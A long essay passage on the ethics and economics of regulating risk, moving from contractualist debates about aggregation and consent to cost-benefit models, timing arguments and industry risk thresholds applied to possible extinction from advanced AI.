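Scanlon thinks Jones's colleagues must free him. Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. People may object only on their own behalf, so Scanlon compares Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer's loss is nearly as bad as an hour of agony. When the harms are equal, Scanlon lets numbers break the tie, so rescuers who can save either one person or five should save the five.

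### Fried's objection

Most people probably agree about Jones, but regulators rarely face such a choice. They usually deal with small risks to people whom nobody can identify in advance. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Barbara Fried (2015) argues that Scanlon's approach fails for such risks. She points to another of his examples, in which a company wants to build new transmission towers to improve television reception. In a project of that size, some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Scanlon still allows the project if the builders take adequate precautions.

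The benefit to viewers is as trivial as before, and the harm is as serious. Scanlon's explanation is that the builders merely fail to prevent accidents, while Jones's colleagues would be refusing to help someone in need. Fried suspects the real difference is that Jones's suffering is certain and the workers' injuries are not, but doubts that this difference matters morally.

Suppose a vaccine kills one in a million recipients, and a government vaccinates ten million people. An official can describe the same programme as a tiny risk to each person or as ten expected deaths. Almost any useful activity will kill someone if enough people do it for long enough. If every future victim could veto the activity that will kill them, people could do almost nothing. The philosopher John Broome called this "moral gridlock".

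Contractualists can avoid gridlock by giving a veto only to victims who are already known. But their theory then protects hardly anyone except people like the trapped technician, and it leaves nearly all questions of regulation to aggregation. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes the same difficulty. Contractualists can easily explain why people should save one woman's life rather than spare a great many others a headache, but their answer is much less clear when nobody knows the outcomes in advance.

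Fried's objection defeats a complete ban on aggregation. It does not show that regulators must add up every gain and loss, because they could restrict aggregation without banning it. Contractualists have tried two main ways of applying their theory to uncertain harms.

### Judging a policy by people's prospects

One is to judge a policy *ex ante*, meaning by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. The philosopher Johann Frick is a leading defender of this view. Suppose n people each face the same probability p of a harm that they value at L, and each receives a benefit worth b. The policy improves everyone's prospects if

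b > pL

A cost-benefit analyst multiplies both sides of b > pL by n and asks whether nb > npL. The n cancels, so the two tests give the same answer. Fried expects them to agree for most accidental harms.

The tests can give different results when some people bear the risk and others receive the benefit. In Waisman's bridge example, safety netting fails a cost-benefit test. But it would halve each worker's 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which is worth $2,500 to each worker, and would cost each resident only $2. Waisman would therefore require the netting, and he offers this comparison between individuals as an answer to Fried.

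Fried accepts that unequal risks deserve special treatment but thinks they are exceptions. They may be exceptions in road traffic, where most people both impose and face risks. His claim is less convincing for dangerous workplaces and polluting factories, where regulators often know which group is in danger.

Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, proposes that regulators permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. They could impose strict safety standards or require the people who benefit to share their gains with those at risk.

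If the chemical plant installs only control A, each neighbour faces a 1 in 2,500 chance of death a year. At $12m a life, the owners would have to pay each neighbour $4,800 a year in compensation, or $48m in total. Control B would cut the payments by $24m but cost $30m, so the owners would rather pay than install it. The neighbours would be richer, but the plant would take only the precautions that cost-benefit analysis requires, and four neighbours would still die each year.

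Judging by prospects can also give strange results. In an example by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred people are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Someone nearby can disarm it but will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. Otherwise, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has a 1 in 100 chance of being the victim, so each worker's expected loss is a tenth as bad as pneumonia (10 × 0.01 = 0.1). If only individual prospects count, the person is permitted to leave the mine. Cost-benefit analysis more plausibly favors disarming it, because the workers' combined expected loss is ten times as bad as pneumonia.

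The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that a policy can be wrong even if people might have agreed to it in advance. Suppose a town lets its ambulances speed, which saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Everyone's chance of survival improves, and Kamm accepts the policy. The town could save still more lives by making it impossible for drivers to brake for a pedestrian whenever braking would result in five patients dying. Kamm rejects this policy because the driver would be running over someone who no longer has any reason to accept the risk.

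*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also cannot explain why the victims of permitted risks should be compensated. If a policy was fair to everyone because it improved their prospects, its victims seem to have no grounds for complaint.

### Judging a policy by the harms people suffer

The other approach judges a policy *ex post*, by the harms people actually suffer. Someone killed by the policy can then object to the full loss of their life, however unlikely their death was beforehand. Fried attributes this view to Scanlon, although other readers disagree. The ex post approach leads to much stricter limits because, on this view, a small benefit to each of many people cannot justify even one death.

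To avoid gridlock, Scanlon also considers what people would lose if nobody could act in ways that put others at risk, and concludes that such a ban would be "too confining". Fried thinks this looks like ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and that Scanlon has to explain how it differs.

A contractualist could answer that the comparison is still between individuals. A ban on all risky activity would stop each person from farming, travelling or building a home, and losing all of that might be as bad as being killed. This defends risky activity in general, but not every project. Nobody's life would be ruined if a company did not build transmission towers, so Scanlon still needs another reason to allow them.

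On Fried's reading, the philosopher Rahul Kumar holds that someone who knows a principle will kill them may object only to how much it raises an average person's risk. Fried thinks this brings back aggregation. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. This is attractive because both matter to people, but a regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

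### Keating's replies to his critics

In *Between absolutism and efficiency* (2019), Keating argues for a standard between a complete ban on serious risks and unlimited aggregation. Keating explains that these can seem to be the only choices because philosophers answered utilitarianism with rights that work like vetoes. Such rights can rule out slavery, but a society that ruled out all serious risks would have to forbid driving. Critics conclude that cost-benefit analysis is the only practical alternative. Keating answers that the safe-level and feasibility standards also make trade-offs, based on how urgently people need what they stand to lose.

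Mark Grady, one of the critics, had cited a case about a woman injured by a loud noise on her telephone line. A storm had brought a power cable down onto the line, and she argued that the company should have insulated the cable or hung a basket beneath it. The court rejected both measures because either would have increased the danger of electrocution to people in the street. Grady called this cost-benefit analysis. Keating points out that the court compared one danger with another and did not need to put a price on either. Keating is right, but the case was easier than most because both choices threatened people's safety, whereas a regulator usually has to compare injuries with money.

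Another critic, Dan Priel, argued that people's objections to cost-benefit analysis come from psychological quirks, such as caring more about victims they can identify. Keating replies that people also have particular responsibilities to those they endanger. The company that made the latex gloves could not have settled the injured technologist's claim by giving the money to a cancer charity, even if the gift would have saved more lives. This is a good argument about companies, but it is less useful for a government agency, which may be responsible for protecting both groups.

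Keating also writes that statistical lives "don't exist" and are only a theoretical construct. That is misleading, because the ten people the vaccine will kill are real, even though nobody can name them yet.

In *Reasonableness and Risk*, Keating (2025) answers critics of his book of the same name. He accepts that regulators have to balance harms against benefits, but says they must give priority to avoiding harm. He also thinks that reasonable conduct requires people to be able to justify a risky decision to those it affects, not just to show that it serves the general good. For example, a jury punished the carmaker Chrysler over a faulty minivan door latch after hearing that the company had decided that lawsuits would cost less than repairs. Keating thinks jurors are right to expect more precaution than cost-benefit analysis requires, though economists often call such verdicts irrational.

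Keating tolerates insignificant risks because ending all activity would damage people's lives more, and he gives the same answer to gridlock. He admits that these risks will certainly injure some people severely. But a person killed by such a risk would usually have been better off if others had given up the activity that caused it. His answer therefore works best when people judge the risks in advance, so he too seems to rely partly on prospects. He can still reject much of cost-benefit analysis, because he does not let small benefits outweigh significant risks of serious harm.

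### Why consent cannot settle the matter

A person who freely accepts a risk has less reason to complain about it. Scanlon requires the tower workers to consent to their risks, but Waisman doubts that consent is always free, because an unemployed worker may take a dangerous job to support a family. Nobody has asked the plant's neighbours for their consent.

Requiring everyone's consent would not work for large projects. Suppose each person has a 99.99 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all 10,000 of the plant's neighbours agree is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. With 100,000 neighbours, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. Some might also refuse in the hope of being paid more. Keating raises this problem in his reply to Mark Geistfeld, who would sometimes value safety at the price people would accept for giving it up. Keating argues that if people have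 a right to be free of a risk, they may refuse to sell that right at any price.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people. But without a veto, individuals cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent.

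Elsewhere, Hansson suggests a different test, under which a person may be exposed to a risk if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving might pass, since drivers endanger one another and all benefit from the roads. For the plant to pass, its neighbours would need a comparable benefit. Häggström instead asks for democratic approval through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and wrote in August 2025 that neither condition had been met.

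Democratic approval gives a decision legitimacy, but it differs from informed consent because people who vote against a risk can still be exposed to it, whereas a patient who refuses an operation doesn't have one. A majority could also vote to put a toxic waste dump in a poor town, and the town's residents could still make the same complaint based on the separateness of persons. Fried considers giving such residents extra votes, but sees no obvious way to decide whether they should have two each or ten. The problem is greater for AI because a national election excludes foreigners and children, whom a catastrophe could also kill.

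### When everyone could die

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver shares that risk, but this doesn't make the offer reasonable. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Häggström says the head of an AI company has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people.

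Human extinction differs from the chemical plant's pollution because it would also kill the developers, investors and customers who benefit from taking the risk. This weakens the argument from separateness, which is most persuasive when some people profit from the deaths of others.

But people could still have very different prospects. Suppose that developing AI quickly adds a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction but brings life-extending medicines 20 years sooner than a safer approach would. An 80-year-old who would otherwise live eight more years loses about a month of life expectancy and might gain several years from the medicines. A ten-year-old who would otherwise live another 75 years loses nine months. The child gains much less from the faster approach, because the safer one would also provide the medicines by the time the child is 30. So the child could reasonably object to a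 risk that the 80-year-old could reasonably accept.

People who expect to gain little from AI have a similar complaint. Philosophers compare them to Amish farmers who live under a flight path but hardly benefit from air travel. The farmers' complaint is weak because a plane is very unlikely to hit them, but a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI would be a much stronger reason to object.

People who did not agree to a risk can also complain about it, even if they expect to benefit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, partly because AI might prevent other catastrophes. His willingness to accept that risk gives him no authority to accept it for someone else. Häggström adds that nobody should apply such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more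 likely than not after 35 releases.

Judging risks only by the harm people would suffer would make nearly any extinction risk unacceptable. But Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that leads to a global catastrophe, so anyone who takes this approach still has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

Contractualists also find it hard to account for people who would never be born, since those people could not complain. Someone who adds up welfare can count the lives they would have had, so aggregation may give a stronger reason to prevent extinction than contractualism does.

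### What would settle the disagreement

Better information about who benefits and who bears the risk would settle many practical disputes. If everyone shares the benefits and risks about equally, the ex ante view and cost-benefit analysis will usually give the same answer. If a small group bears most of the risk, regulators can find out whether further precautions would protect that group at little cost to each person who pays for them.

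More accurate estimates of risk would not settle whether a victim's complaint should count in full or be discounted because the harm was once unlikely. A higher value of a statistical life would not protect Jones either, since the benefits to a large enough audience could still outweigh the harm to him. Surveys could show that most people would rescue him, but Fried would say they are reacting to a victim they can picture.

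Settling the moral disagreement requires explaining why people's complaints should be judged at one time rather than another. Fried imagines that Jane agrees in advance that rescuers should save five people instead of one, then objects when she learns that she is the one. Jane is the same person both times, and more information about the risk would not help the rescuers decide which of her answers to follow.

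## Costs and benefits when AI could cause a catastrophe

At the chemical plant, cost-benefit analysis was the most lenient of the three standards. When everyone could die, the same method can require enormous spending on safety. But the analysis must also count what people would gain from advanced AI, and in some models those gains justify a large chance of extinction.

### The value of a small reduction in risk

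Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. In the United States, which has 340 million people, that would save an expected 340,000 lives (340 million × 0.001). If each life is valued at $10 million, slightly less than American agencies use, the precaution is worth $3.4 trillion, or about 12 percent of the country's annual output. The cost-justified standard would require the precaution if it cost less than that.

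The same calculation gives the smallest reduction in risk that justifies a given cost. A $100 billion precaution is justified if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by at least 1 in 34,000, and a $1 billion precaution is justified if it lowers that chance by at least 1 in 3.4 million.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more cautious calculation. They consider a ten-year package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion or fewer people, and assume that the package would make one 0.1 percentage points less likely. They then value the package in three steps:

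1. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7m each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80 percent of that benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test without counting benefits to distant generations. Longtermists, who give great weight to the future, often argue for preventing extinction because of the vast number of people who might live if humanity survives. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a policy based on that argument because it could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

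Most of their inputs are deliberately low. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, a value of $11.8m per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The least certain input is the risk reduction. They defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by suggesting that, across 1,000 worlds like this one, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the costs they list, and most of the rest goes on pandemics. Their argument strongly supports paying for more AI safety research. It does not show whether governments should slow AI down, which could also delay new medicines.

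### How much to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to AI alone. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in ten years' time. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Jones values a life at $10m and gives no weight to future generations.

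The best choice in this example is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

The result is sensitive to how well the money works. In the model, it is worth spending something only if, approximately,

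ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. In the main example, the product ξTW is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if spending were a fifth as effective.

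Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. On average the best amount to spend on safety was 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was nothing. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, such as an extinction risk of between 0 and 2 percent. With a range of 0 to 10 percent, it rises to 20.7 percent. Safety researchers probably could not use trillions of dollars a year at first, but they could use far less and still reach 1 percent of GDP, and the best amount was at least that much in most of the simulations.

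### How much risk to accept

The spending paper assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024, Jones asks whether people should use it at all. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American today. The loss from another year is therefore 6 percent of a year's consumption (1% × 6), compared with a gain of 10 percent.

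As people get richer, v rises because extra money adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. Society should stop using the AI when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on risk aversion, written as γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the less extra consumption matters to people who already have plenty.

With γ = 1, people should keep going for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, they should never start, because even at the outset the loss of 12 percent would exceed the gain.

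Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt AI. If they survive, they enjoy faster growth for ever and perhaps longer lives. For γ = 2, with Jones's other assumptions, welfare is proportional to

W = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate, g is the growth rate and 0.01 is the discount rate, adjusted for births. Without AI, Jones assumes a death rate of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, so W is 325. With growth of 10 percent, W is 341.7. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. The table gives Jones's results for other cases.

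| What AI provides if people survive | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10%, and death rates halve | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, and death rates halve | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth makes little difference, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. Halving the death rate matters much more, since it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If growth stayed at 2 percent and AI only halved the death rate, the highest acceptable risk under the formula for γ = 2 would still be about 26 percent. So for anyone who is even moderately risk-averse, the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on medicine rather than economic growth.

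Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Including it can change the answer. Suppose AI would raise growth to 10 percent and halve death rates, but now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. For γ = 2, adopting it immediately gives an expected welfare of 366, compared with 325 from never adopting it. But if ten years of safety work would reduce the risk to 5 percent, waiting would give about 413.

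### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) now or wait. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery, since everyone alive will eventually die without a medical breakthrough, which superintelligence might provide.

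Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x can be as high as 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

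He then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting another year makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. It is best to launch when the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the present death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best moment is when it reaches 18.6 percent. Another year would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, roughly what people lose by facing another year of ordinary mortality. The table applies Bostrom's formula to several cases.

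| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research achieves little, launching is optimal in the model even at a very high risk, because waiting hardly reduces that risk. Bostrom's later versions add discounting, risk aversion and better quality of life. They also assume that safety research will be most productive once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of these versions, the best course is to move quickly until superintelligence is available, then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to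 berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes. He also says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and ignores what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and fears that policymakers will use the calculations to justify developing AI quickly. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that the paper examines one part of a complicated ethical question and does not present his overall view.

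That answers the charge of recklessness better than it answers the objection about preferences. Bostrom's simple model also averages across people in a way few would accept. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The model treats this the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones notes that his own model has a similar feature, and that many people consider extinction worse than an equal individual risk of death, which would justify lower limits on risk.

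### Newer economic models

Jones and Bostrom both need to know how much safer AI becomes if people wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats this as the central unknown. Its main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control as the risk of developing AI at full speed. A developer could instead use all its computing power for safety research for a time, then follow its original development path. Because computing power quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to repeat that path, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety.

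Under one version of this plan, the risk falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Almost any cost-benefit analyst would accept that exchange. But the scenario's risk estimates are judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

Houlden (2024) also extends the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option to pause. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code and reported that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

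The costs and benefits of AI also depend on how safe the world would be without it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that in many models a world without further technological progress is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster growth can reduce the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. This is a good objection to stopping all progress, but it does not show that every dangerous technology should be developed as fast as possible.

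Even a correct calculation of the costs and benefits to society would not determine what AI companies do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers who would both suffer in a catastrophe. A planner acting for both counts both losses, and so requires a larger benefit before deploying AI than a developer who counts only its own. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, companies race to build artificial general intelligence even when achieving it has a negative expected value for them. So when the cost-justified standard favors waiting, it may take a regulator to make companies wait.

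### Prices from small risks

The value of a statistical life applies to small risks, and even a cut of 0.1 percentage points is large for it. Multiplying it by larger cuts soon gives absurd results. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than GDP per person. Avoiding a 50 percent risk would be worth $5m, which very few people could pay.

An analyst could instead ask how much people would have to be paid to accept the risk. Many would refuse any amount for a high chance of death. The answers to the two questions are similar for small risks but very different for large ones, so the $3.4 trillion figure is much more reliable than a price for extinction itself.

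The price is also based on situations in which other people survive. Someone who accepts a dangerous job expects their family, friends and country to outlast them. Extinction would destroy all of these and prevent future generations from existing. Adding up 340 million individual lives leaves out that loss, so the figure is probably too low for anyone who cares about the loss.

### Discounting

If the precaution worth $3.4 trillion prevented deaths 50 years from now, its value today would be about $1.3 trillion at a discount rate of 2 percent, but only $115 billion at 7 percent. The choice of rate matters less for AI if the danger is only a few years away.

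A low discount rate does not always favour caution, however. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because many future people would also live longer. In this case Jones sets the discount rate so that it almost cancels out population growth, and the distant future then dominates the sum. The 91.2 percent figure is therefore a stronger reason to doubt this extreme setting than to accept so high a risk.

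### Losses without a limit

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected cost of a catastrophe can be infinite. He was writing about climate change, but the same problem can arise with other risks. Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of happening, and each tenfold increase in cost makes a disaster ten times less likely. Each size of disaster then adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If each tenfold increase instead made a disaster a hundred times less likely, the total would be about $11 billion.

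Statisticians call the first pattern "fat-tailed". Data on ordinary accidents cannot show which pattern is correct, because nobody has observed the largest disasters. Weitzman concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis could depend mostly on the analyst's assumptions about those disasters. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the infinite result holds only under limited conditions.

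An analyst can avoid an infinite expected loss by setting a maximum loss. At $10m each, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80,000 trillion. Using that figure as the maximum would limit the expected loss in the example to about $50 billion. Counting future generations as well would raise it, so the choice of maximum can determine the result of the analysis.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

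A similar problem arises when the probability is tiny but the harm is enormous. Häggström quotes an older claim by Bostrom that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, if you count the people who might live in future. At $10m a life, that comes to $1,000 trillion. A regulator who took such a figure literally could justify almost any restriction by imagining some remote way it might prevent extinction.

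The economist James Broughel warns against reasoning from such probabilities. One difficulty is that the same reasoning can support opposite policies. One person could argue that a restriction on AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and another that it has the same chance of causing extinction by delaying a cure for a plague. A regulator could not determine from any evidence which chance was larger.

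The usual answer is that the estimated risk from AI is not tiny. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Experts disagree widely about such figures, but even a 1 percent risk is not too remote for a regulator to take seriously, and people buy fire insurance against much smaller risks.

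This answers Broughel's warning for AI risk as a whole, but not for every precaution. By the earlier calculation, a $1 billion safeguard passes a cost-benefit test if it reduces the risk by 1 in 3.4 million, and nobody can measure a reduction that small. The regulator should at least ask for evidence that the safeguard stops a specific route to catastrophe, such as a test showing that it blocks most attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Multiplying an arbitrary risk reduction by 340 million lives would not provide that evidence. The regulator should also compare the safeguard with other ways of spending the money.

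### Why governments seldom do the calculation

These problems are difficult, but Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, finds that the main obstacles in the United States are procedural. An agency usually decides to regulate something before it analyses the costs and benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, then checks the analysis, but it has nothing to review unless an agency proposes a rule.

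This arrangement can stop a bad regulation, but it does little to make agencies write one that is needed. Livermore argues that governments are much more likely to worsen catastrophic risks by failing to act than by acting unwisely. Agencies set their priorities in response to recent accidents and to pressure from courts, Congress, the president and interest groups, and a disaster that has never happened creates little such pressure. Courts do not usually ask whether an agency could have done more good by working on something else.

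Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a regular review of catastrophic risks across the government, with public comments and extra staff. The review would look for worthwhile measures that no agency had proposed, including research funding and new laws. The proposal has precedents. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent agencies "prompt letters" suggesting rules they had overlooked, and under Barack Obama, agencies searched their existing rules for ones to improve.

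Livermore's case is convincing for measures that would pass a cost-benefit test under almost any assumptions, such as cheap monitoring for dangerous pathogens. A better review procedure would not settle whether to delay advanced AI, because the answer depends on the assumptions. President Trump's January 2025 order, which requires agencies to identify ten rules to repeal for each new one, also makes it harder to act on such a review.

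Another obstacle is that much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to people in other countries. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh argued that markets and governments are likely to spend too little on prevention, partly because it is a global public good, which protects every country whether or not it pays. American officials who count only American lives ignore more than 95 percent of the people whom reducing extinction risk would protect.

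### The assumptions that matter most

The value of γ largely determines whether greater wealth can justify a substantial risk of extinction. Economists can test a value of γ by comparing what richer and poorer people pay for safety. In Jones's model, a 10 percent rise in consumption raises the monetary value of a year of life by about 12 percent if γ is 1, and by about 23 percent if γ is 2. Such comparisons are imperfect because they involve small risks and modest differences in income, whereas Jones's results concern people who might become many times richer.

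If γ is 2 or more, the most important question is how much more AI would extend people's lives than safer technology could. Clinical trials of treatments that slow ageing would help answer it. If researchers could develop such treatments with specialised AI systems that pose little risk of extinction, people would have much less reason to gamble on superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a considerably longer wait.

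The case for waiting also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Developers could test whether safety methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next, more capable one. They could also record how many dangerous failures each method prevents and what it costs. The results would show whether a year's delay was likely to make AI much safer or only postpone the same danger, although they would not reveal the probability of extinction.

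## A safe level for catastrophic AI risk

A regulator applying the safe-level standard to advanced AI can ignore the technology's value but must decide which of its risks are significant. Justice Stevens's examples in the Benzene case concerned one person's exposure to a chemical, so they are of little help in judging an event that could kill millions of people at once.

Häggström approaches the problem by imagining the release of a single AI model. If it had a 1 in 10^30 chance of ending civilisation, nobody would have reason to object. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be

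8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths

Häggström calls this "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He does not say that the number alone makes the release wrong, because he shares the usual doubts about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses. The toll also depends on whether future people are included. With Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people, the same one-in-a-million chance would mean 10 billion expected lives lost. Häggström now considers that argument unnecessary, since the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

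### Limits in other industries

Like HSE, many regulators set separate limits for the risk of an individual's death and the risk of accidents that kill many people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that many regulators use the same limit for individuals, a 1 in a million chance of death a year. Their limits for large accidents vary far more.

The table converts several limits to a yearly chance. The reactor figures come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, and the aircraft figure assumes 3,000 hours of flying a year.

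| Activity | Event | Limit as stated | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reactor | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| American bridge | Structural failure | About 1 in 4,300 over 75 years | 1 in 320,000 |
| American airliner | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 1 in 330,000 |
| American reactor | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year | 1 in a million |
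| British transport of dangerous substances | Accident killing 1,000 people | Acceptable at 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear industry | Accident killing 1,000 people | 10^−5/N² a year for 10 × N deaths | 1 in a billion |
| Swiss industrial sites and tunnels | Accident killing 1,000 people | Acceptable at 1 in 100 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion |

These events differ in severity, since a reactor core can melt without killing anyone. Even so, the Swiss limit for 1,000 deaths is 100,000 times stricter than the British one, so there is no single safe level for a regulator to copy.

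Regulators wrote these limits for local accidents, and none covers an event that could kill everyone. The result of extending them to such an event depends on the formula. American guidelines for federal dams keep the expected number of deaths roughly constant over part of their range, so the allowed probability of a failure that would kill 1,000 people is about a hundredth of that for one that would kill ten. Extending HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people in the same proportion to 8 billion deaths gives 1 in 800 billion a year. The Dutch limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, which gives about 1 in 64 billion trillion. Nobody could show that any powerful technology meets limits like these.

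### Limits proposed for AI

*Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests purely illustrative limits for AI risks of 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. It does not give a period for any of them. If the limit for loss of control applied to each year, and losing control meant extinction, it would allow 80,000 expected deaths a year. If it applied to a decade, it would be about as strict as the usual limit for individuals.

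The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) would require developers of many advanced systems to prove that the risk of major harm is below a level chosen by national authorities. As a precedent, it cites a limit of one in a million a year for meltdowns at American nuclear plants. However, Behrens and Özcan give that figure for large releases of radioactivity, and one in 10,000 a year for core damage.

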